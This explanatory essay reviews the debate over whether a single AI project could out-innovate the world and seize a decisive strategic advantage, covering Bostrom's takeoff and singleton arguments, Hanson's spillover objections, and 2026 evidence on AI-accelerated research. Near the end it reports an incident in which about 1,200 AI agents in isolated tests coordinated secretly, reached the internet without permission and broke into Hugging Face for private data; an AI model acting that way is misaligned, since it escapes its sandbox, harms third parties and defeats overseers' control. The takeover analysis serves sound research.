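# Distributed innovation and multipolar outcomes as objections to a single dominant AI project

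## Background: why one AI project was expected to dominate

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence disagree about who would hold power once machines can outdo people at nearly all mental work. Some expect the first project that gets there to outpace everyone else and end up controlling the world, while others expect many firms, states and machines to advance more or less together, with nobody in overall charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the best-known case for a single winner. The most persistent critic of that case has been Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked for nine years as an AI researcher.

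### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could then set up a *singleton*, a world order with one effective decision-maker at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this decision-maker as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

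The idea of a singleton covers more than dictatorship. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code could count if enough people followed it and made others comply. The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, a world with advanced AI in which no single agent takes control. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but part of his evidence was the long drift from hunting bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies, which did not involve AI. So one can doubt that an AI project will take over and still expect a singleton.

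*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A *local explosion*, informally called "foom", is a takeoff inside one project that starts with a tiny share of world resources and ends stronger than everyone else. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a single machine that at first loses to one person with ordinary tools, then within weeks or so easily takes over the entire world.

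That description mixes two questions, how fast AI improves and whether the improvement stays in one place. Hanson agrees that change could be fast. He estimated from historical data that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Each new growth mode (a long period of roughly steady doubling) was about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, noted that another jump of that size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Hanson forecast in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, that the next doubling time would be a week to a month.

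But this is a forecast for the whole economy. Output could double every fortnight in a world of ten thousand competing firms without any of them ruling the others. A project could also, in principle, come to dominate when progress is slow, by gaining a little on its rivals every year for decades. Evidence that AI is improving very quickly therefore does not settle who will end up with the power.

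### The debate and its dates

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, before the debate over where one would happen. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. His argument does not establish whether this would take place in one laboratory or across an industry.

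Hanson and Yudkowsky took up that second point in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 18 November Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. By their account, their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

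The second of those odds is Hanson's reading of an opponent's view, and "over 10%" could mean almost any degree of confidence above that. The term "hand-coded" is also dated. Hanson listed two feasible routes to machine intelligence. Programmers could write it directly, from a few big insights and many little ones, or they could build software that reproduces a particular human brain. Developers have since got much further by training neural networks on data, which fits neither description well.

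The two met again for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the most systematic case for a single winner. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book, posting weekly from September 2014 into 2015, and much of the careful criticism of Bostrom's argument comes from those posts and their comments. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described in detail a rival outcome, an economy of emulated human minds with many competing powers.

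The expectation of a single winner persisted after all this. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, holds that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that belief in such a decisive military advantage might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence, but that the same belief makes the race self-defeating because it raises the risk of war between great powers. As recently as January 2026, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* complained that most discussion of AI had assumed a singleton, sometimes with an argument from foom and sometimes with no argument.

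### Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom begins his argument by plotting the capability of the most advanced AI system over time against two fixed baselines. The human baseline is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. Takeoff starts when the system reaches this level. The civilisation baseline is higher and represents the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Takeoff ends when the system reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, some way above the civilisation baseline.

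Both lines are flat because Bostrom anchors them to the time of writing. In his review, Hanson instead took the flatness as a sign that the project is not sharing its innovations with the rest of the world and that everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime. On either reading, a system that passes the upper line has not necessarily surpassed its contemporaries, who may have better tools than people had in 2014.

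Somewhere along the curve lies the *crossover*, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from outsiders. Bostrom defines it with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it, and the rest of the world, whose better chips and published ideas the project can use. The system reaches the crossover when it contributes more than the project and the rest of the world combined. Hanson doubts that one small project's system could reach this point, because it would have to outweigh the many firms that share in innovation.

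*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on this part of the book, uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary organisation is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvements then arrive about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. To reach the crossover, Google's products would have to do so much of its employees' work that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

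Bostrom expects effort to rise throughout the takeoff. A human-level machine attracts money and researchers, and later the machine supplies the effort itself. After that crossover, each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as capability rises. In Bostrom's example of the faster case, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable a little under 18 months after the crossover. Capability in the equation then goes to infinity, which Bostrom takes as a sign that physical limits would intervene.

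Recalcitrance might be low just when it matters, partly because a project could quickly add hardware and its AI could quickly learn by reading. A project whose AI runs on a desktop computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. An AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a machine's speed could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read, and why its makers would have left cheap and useful hardware unbought. Later developments support this objection. Developers taught large language models to read by training them on vast amounts of internet text, and the leading models already need whole data centres, so developers were already drawing on both resources when the systems became capable.

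The post also restates Bostrom's argument in ten steps and disputes it, singling out the fifth step. That step claims that before the crossover, either the effort going into the system is enough to make growth explosive without any feedback, or the crossover is close. Bostrom gives reasons to expect more effort, but doesn't estimate how much more, or how much a system would need before it produced most of its own progress. Effort on promising technologies often increases without leading to explosive growth.

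Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, so people can do little beyond what they have prepared beforehand. A moderate one takes months or years, which is long enough for existing institutions to react but not for people to build new ones. A slow one takes decades or centuries, which leaves time to negotiate treaties, train experts and make repeated attempts. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but the argument could not rule it out.

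### How far ahead leaders have been

Whether one project wins depends on both speed and the *lead*, the time by which that project is ahead of the next. Bostrom estimated the lead from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
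| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The dates for the fusion bomb look inconsistent with the gap because the Soviet Union tested a simpler device in 1953 and a true two-stage bomb only in November 1955.)

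The sample is small and covers one pair of rivals in one period. The laggard often had help from spies and published information. Bostrom adds a case from mathematics, which may be closer to software. British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, some years before academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom concludes from these cases that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. That seems fair, although half of the six gaps in the table are four months or less.

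A lead of that length is longer than a fast takeoff, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, the same lead is a small fraction of the total time, so several projects would go through the takeoff at once. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

The advantage a project gets from a head start depends strongly on how fast capability grows. If one project is ahead by a time L, and capability doubles in a time D, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two weeks, a six-month lead is 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. If capability doubles every two years, the same lead is a quarter of a doubling, and the leader is about 1.2 times as capable, an advantage that firms and armies routinely face in their rivals.

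A short lead can give a similar advantage to a long one if capability doubles faster. With a two-week doubling time, the shortest gap in the table, one month, would make the leader about 4.5 times as capable. With a two-year doubling time, the longest gap, five years, would make it less than 6 times as capable.

An 8,000-fold lead over the nearest rival would not necessarily give a project power over the world. In a guest note to Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The calculation behind the 8,000 figure also assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader at a fixed delay, without learning from the leader. If copying cut that delay from six months to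 two weeks, the lead would shrink to a factor of 2.

Bostrom argued that the leading project could also pull far ahead in a moderate takeoff, which is probably the most original part of his argument. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Although the two takeoffs overlap by six months, the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first is over the top and accelerating down the other side.

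The accelerating model described above shows the same effect in numbers. If two projects follow that curve six months apart, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover, and about 2.3 times as capable a year later. Just under six months after that, when the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower, though still six months ahead. Observers who compared the two projects only before the crossover would have thought the race was close.

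Bostrom concedes that imitation makes a single dominant project less likely, because followers who can copy the frontrunner tend to catch up. But copying may not help projects that fall too far behind. The leader may have moved to methods that do not work on older systems, or may be able to stop leaks and sabotage its rivals. An AI whose parts have no private interests would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

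### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate only if it used that advantage. Bostrom observed that an agency with such a lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its security. It is less clear whether it would choose to. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world with them.

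Participants in Grace's group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities might have secured American domination. Another doubted that destroying a few more cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. If the sceptic is right, the American monopoly was never a decisive advantage, and we can infer little from American restraint about how the holder of a decisive advantage would act.

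Grace summarises Bostrom as arguing that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, partly because of its attitude to risk. A government would almost certainly refuse an even chance of world supremacy or destruction. An AI might accept if it had neither that caution nor moral prohibitions, and if more resources would always serve its goals better. This argument depends on the goals the AI's makers have given it, so it is weaker than the argument about leads, which requires no assumption about motives.

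A holder with decent motives would also have reasons to go ahead. Bostrom lists problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and a singleton could in principle end both. But no outside power could correct a singleton's mistakes. When a state goes bad today, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people that things could be run differently. Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance a singleton might last forever.

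## The argument that no project can out-innovate the world

Hanson put his objection to a local explosion most compactly in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*. His argument has five premises:

1. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the world only by growing faster than the world does.
2. Growth of this kind comes from innovation, so the project must innovate much faster than everyone outside it, and they are already trying as hard as they can.
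3. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and most tasks draw on many separate modules. So there is no one place to improve it, and a system that innovates well across the board needs thousands of better modules.
4. Better software helps people write still better software, but this feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project.
5. A project could keep its improvements secret, but then it could not sell them, and it would lose the revenue that pays for growth.

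Hanson concludes that a project as large as those that built atomic bombs or rockets could not produce nearly enough innovation for a takeover.

The argument covers only growth, so it does not apply to a project that seized resources by force or theft. A project could also grow faster than the world without meeting Hanson's requirement that it innovate more than everyone else combined. A start-up that doubles its revenue every year outgrows the economy while contributing almost nothing to the world's stock of inventions, though a firm almost never keeps this up until it is a hundred thousand times larger. A project would therefore have to out-innovate everyone else combined only towards the end of its rise.

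Hanson argues that the premise about modules is consistent with some people being better than others at almost everything, which might otherwise suggest a single faculty that a programmer could improve. If most tasks use many modules, scores on different tasks will rise and fall together even when the modules vary independently.

Modern AI is a harder case for him. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) thinks that AI's intelligence comes from one fairly simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. AI also uses many techniques aimed at particular abilities, which may make it look like ordinary software from a distance, but Pachocki thinks these mostly harness the intelligence that training produces. If so, improving that one process could improve many skills at once.

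Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models hardly got better at raw prediction in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at around the time developers began to train models to reason at length. It did not speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest that developers had not aimed their training at that kind of task. This uneven progress is roughly what one would expect from Hanson's picture of many modules.

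His predictions about timing have held up much worse. The review says that software may rival human abilities "in centuries", and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he puts human-level AI at least a century away. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. An error this large should lower our confidence in Hanson's account of how software improves, though it doesn't settle whether the improvement stays within one project.

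### The blacksmith

Hanson illustrates the argument with the history of industry. Industry took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places have to run it. But someone in the year 1000 who knew only that industry was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith creating it in his workshop and then threatening the town with it.

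The analogy is a good reason not to picture a whole economy's worth of abilities as an object that somebody makes, but it does not show that advanced AI is like industry. Someone in 1900 who had heard rumours of atomic energy and pictured one secret project building a terrible weapon would have been right.

AI is also easier to multiply than industry, because a laboratory can run another copy of a trained model on any suitable chips, while a mill owner had to build each new mill. And the analogy is about a single workshop, so it is weak evidence about larger units such as countries. Britain, which industrialised first, had one or two per cent of the world's population and came to rule about a quarter of it.

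### A simple model of spillover

A simple model shows how much depends on the premises about growth and feedback. It is an illustration only, since nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose a project starts with a share *s* of the world's productive capacity and grows at a steady rate *g*. Everyone else grows at the rate *fg*, where *f* is the fraction of the project's growth rate that spills over to them because they buy, copy or learn from what it does. The project is then as large as the rest of the world after

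time to parity ≈ ln(1/*s*) / ((1 − *f*)*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a project that starts with one part in 100,000 of world capacity, the formula gives these times:

| Project's doubling time | No spillover (*f* = 0) | Half spills over (*f* = 0.5) | Nine-tenths spills over (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 33 weeks | 66 weeks | 6.4 years |
| Three months | 4.2 years | 8.3 years | 42 years |
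| One year | 17 years | 33 years | 166 years |

If everything spills over (*f* = 1), the project never catches up. When *f* is close to 1, even a small increase greatly lengthens the time it takes to catch up. With a two-week doubling time, raising *f* from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens it from 6.4 years to 64.

The starting share matters less than one might expect. Starting with a thousand times more capacity, or 1% of the world's total, would cut every figure in the table by only 60%. So Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about *f* and *g*. A two-week doubling time would not shock Hanson, given his own forecast for the whole economy. But he doubts that one project could grow that fast while the rest of the world stood still, which amounts to saying that *f* is close to 1.

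Hanson's own estimate of what a local explosion would require was more demanding than the table's. In a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to double about sixty times in roughly a week, or once every 2.8 hours. A project that starts with one part in 100,000 of the economy needs fewer than 17 doublings to reach parity. Although capability and economic share are different measures, a takeover need not be as extreme as the version Hanson attacked.

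The model also shows when secrecy would help a project. Suppose a project that sells its products loses nine-tenths of its advantage to spillover, and secrecy would reduce this to a half. If secrecy did not slow the project's own growth, the gap between its growth rate and everyone else's would be five times as large. Secrecy would therefore widen the gap unless it reduced the project's growth rate by four-fifths or more. If secrecy only cut the spillover from a half to a quarter, it would stop helping once it reduced the project's growth rate by a third.

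Lost revenue is therefore a weaker deterrent than Hanson suggests, at least when a lot would otherwise leak and secrecy prevents it. It is weaker still if the race takes 33 weeks, because a company could live for that long on money it had already raised. But the model leaves out ideas that flow into the project. A secret project may also lose the help of outside researchers, suppliers and customers.

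### Whether feedback compounds inside one system

Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement would be unlike any earlier kind of growth. People have improved their tools, institutions and knowledge for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would remove that constant, and each gain would affect how fast it made the next. Yudkowsky expected such a process to either stall or accelerate rapidly. Steady growth would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely.

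Yudkowsky compared this with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor the average reached about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Someone watching the team stack uranium and graphite for weeks would have seen very little happen until the average passed one.

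Hanson had already described his view of feedback in November 2008, through an imagined business plan. A company called UberTool asks an investor for money because it has found tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought an investor should be wary, because tools help to improve other tools throughout the economy. Most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Many such loops, each feeding others, usually produce ordinary exponential growth.

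Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The tools were influential, but they did not let the team outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because better ways to edit and share documents sped up only a small part of the work and left the thinking to the same human brains.

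The historical record supports Hanson up to a point. Economies full of feedback have grown at fairly steady rates for long periods, so the balance that Yudkowsky thought improbable has occurred. But all of that feedback passed through human brains, as Yudkowsky said, and we can't learn from the record what happens when it no longer has to.

In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to make the question more exact by asking how much further improvement an AI would get by reinvesting its intelligence in itself. Part of his evidence was that natural selection kept favouring larger brains in our ancestors, which suggested to him that returns to better thinking had not fallen steeply. Hanson instead attributes even the rise of humans to shared innovation. He thinks our mental modules are much like those of other primates, and that we beat them because ours differ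 just enough to let us pass innovations on to each other.

Economists now express this threshold in terms of the returns to research effort, or *r*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that once AI does all the research, better software amounts to a larger research workforce, but further improvements also get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

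Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates support Yudkowsky's claim that feedback could run away, although the data are limited. They are less informative about whether the feedback would stay inside one project, because they describe whole fields, in which researchers read each other's papers and build on each other's code. An isolated laboratory might face a lower *r*, and several laboratories that automated their research at about the same time could accelerate together.

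### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI companies now have something much closer to UberTool than Engelbart did. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median user among its researchers who use coding agents made only modest use of them at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median user was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by people in the research organisation.

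That ratio measures the agents' running time, which is a poor guide to how much useful work they do. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has passed Bostrom's crossover, after which a system does more to improve itself than everyone else does. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which they succeeded. OpenAI also warns that its researchers' rising output of code and experiments won't translate fully into faster progress, and that some of the extra experiments may be due to extra computing power.

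By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As a rough calculation, if the remaining 74% still needs people and the automated part takes none of their time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. They could do 10 times as much at 90% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so the slow start is weak evidence about whether an explosion will follow. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI was speeding up its work but that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without help.

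The most striking evidence of acceleration is the record of OpenAI's pretraining losses that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to be an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR, covering 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Huxiu adds that, according to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

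The evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development could have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of human ideas and put unused computing power into a series of larger training runs. This would explain both the flat line that Mowshowitz noticed and the sudden drop after it. Mowshowitz also reports a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

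The backlog seems to explain the timing of the drop at least as well as AI feedback does. Both explanations could be true, since agents could have helped people work through the backlog.

The evidence from Anthropic is harder to judge because much of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Huxiu reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as their historical trend, though other explanations remain possible. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

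The reason for those redactions may be as informative for Hanson's argument as the estimate. Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could use its findings if it released them, and that it can keep at least some of them secret. OpenAI chose to publish its record, though Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two curves do not show which company is ahead, because companies split text into units differently and train on different data.

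So feedback is under way in at least two rival companies, and both sell much of the technology that produces it. A small firm can rent the released models that OpenAI's researchers use, but not the unreleased ones. Mowshowitz sees a further gap in OpenAI's record between its best released model and the next internal one. Hanson's premise that outsiders benefit nearly as much looks reasonable among the leading laboratories, but weaker for everyone else.

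### Whether scarce computing power would stop an explosion

Hanson observed in 2014 that most software innovation seemed to follow advances in hardware, because good ideas could not be used until machines were cheap enough to run them. If that is still true, a laboratory could not produce an intelligence explosion on its own. It would need more chips from the rest of the economy, and money to buy them.

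*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make further algorithms easier to find. In the second, they produce more capable AI, which then does research itself. The second loop weakens if researchers run short of something AI cannot supply, such as human labour for the remaining tasks or computing power for experiments.

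How much the argument weakens depends on how easily one research input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this for research labour and computing power at leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with many more researchers could make progress without many more chips. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, the two inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so adding researchers without chips achieves almost nothing.

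The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in very large models. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI might find better ways to do so. Training runs are another obstacle because they can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

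*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate ways AI can add to research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI work, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, more AI work on some cannot fully make up for those that still need a person. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't be used to tell whether such shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

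Computing power already appears to be scarce inside the laboratories. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power used for one kind of training for such models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for it.

This scarcity supports Hanson's argument, because it makes a laboratory's growth depend on chip makers, power companies and paying customers. But Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are spending a larger fraction of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Hanson's doubts were about projects of roughly that size, and the present industry is now larger. A company this large is no longer the tiny project of the local-explosion story, so it might pull ahead of the world without confirming that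 story.

A single project might also have an enormous AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than it does today, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Hanson's premise that everyone outside a project can out-innovate it rests partly on their greater numbers, and an AI workforce of that size would remove much of this advantage.

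Hanson has since added requirements that bear on such a workforce. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he says that a system able to take over would have to be extremely good at managing its own enormous coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans, goals and actions, not just a tool.

An incident in 2026 offers a little evidence on both points. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They evidently started working together without needing a manager. But they shared a narrow task for a short time, and coordinating a research organisation of millions would be far harder.

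## Few large insights or many small improvements

How far a project can pull ahead of its rivals also depends on the size of its discoveries. *Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In November 2008 Hanson listed it among the factors that decide whether the best competitor in a new technology beats the others narrowly or overwhelmingly. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few factors, but the two disagreed about how lumpy AI progress would be.

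The size of each improvement affects how far ahead luck alone can put one laboratory. Suppose several equally good laboratories are trying to make a system a million times better, and each finds improvements independently and at random. If every improvement doubles performance, the job takes 20 of them. By the time the average laboratory has found 20, one with moderately good luck (one standard deviation, here the square root of 20) has found four or five more, and its system is about 22 times as good as the average. If every improvement adds only 1%, the job takes about 1,400. The same luck then brings 37 extra improvements, which make the system only 1.45 times as good as the average. Luck largely cancels out over so many small steps, so in the second case a laboratory would need some lasting advantage, such as more computing power, to get far ahead.

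Hanson made a related distinction between a system's *architecture*, meaning its few most important and least modular design features, and its *content*, meaning its many small modular parts. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but Hanson found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. That would require a few discoveries about architecture to produce most of the improvement.

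### Engelbart, New York and Cyc

Hanson knew of no real team closer to his imaginary company UberTool than Engelbart's. Engelbart published his plan in 1962, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed.

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Engelbart already had the key ideas, but most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

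Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have beaten the world, but for a different reason. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. An AI that could do the outside world's thinking for itself would escape this limit. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations because he had neither a large community nor an artificial mind, so we can't tell from it which of those an AI project would need.

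In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. He thinks both work well mostly by getting lots of details right, which is why nobody worries that someone with a deep mathematical theory of cities will design a much better one, draw everyone to it and spend the profits on conquest. Those profits could be large, since by one estimate the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. But starting again costs far less in AI than in a city, and developers regularly train new models from scratch.

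Hanson also admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI with random symbols to see what it could still do, and expected Cyc to keep some simple logic and arithmetic but no knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

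Hanson's own years in AI research had left him with a similar impression to Lenat's. He had seen researchers keep rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems that had too little content, which academics had little incentive to supply. That may be a fair description of the field before 2008, but nobody had yet built an AI with broad abilities, so Hanson had no successful case to show him what building one would take.

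### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008, Hanson put numbers on the disagreement. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which made a system twice as effective and gave the project just enough extra ability to find the next one. Together they would improve the system by a factor of

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough for a takeover, which would require many more insights or much more powerful ones. He asked what evidence there was, in AI research or in evolution, for such a dense sequence of insights.

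He probably set the requirement too high, since the 10,000-fold gain that Christiano thought a takeover would need is only about 14 doublings. The project would also have to find the insights quickly and keep them to itself, which is harder. If its rivals learned 15 of the 20, it would be only 32 times ahead of them.

Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from how soon anyone will find them. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised recipes and thought their task was merely difficult. Once scientists understood chemistry, much of that work became easy. He used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He conceded that insights don't come in a regular cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful.

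Hanson accepted that a few insights help with very many problems, but suggested that many more help with only a few, so that the scope of insights follows something like a power law. This does not settle the argument in his favour, because in a power law with a heavy enough tail, the few largest insights account for most of the total gain.

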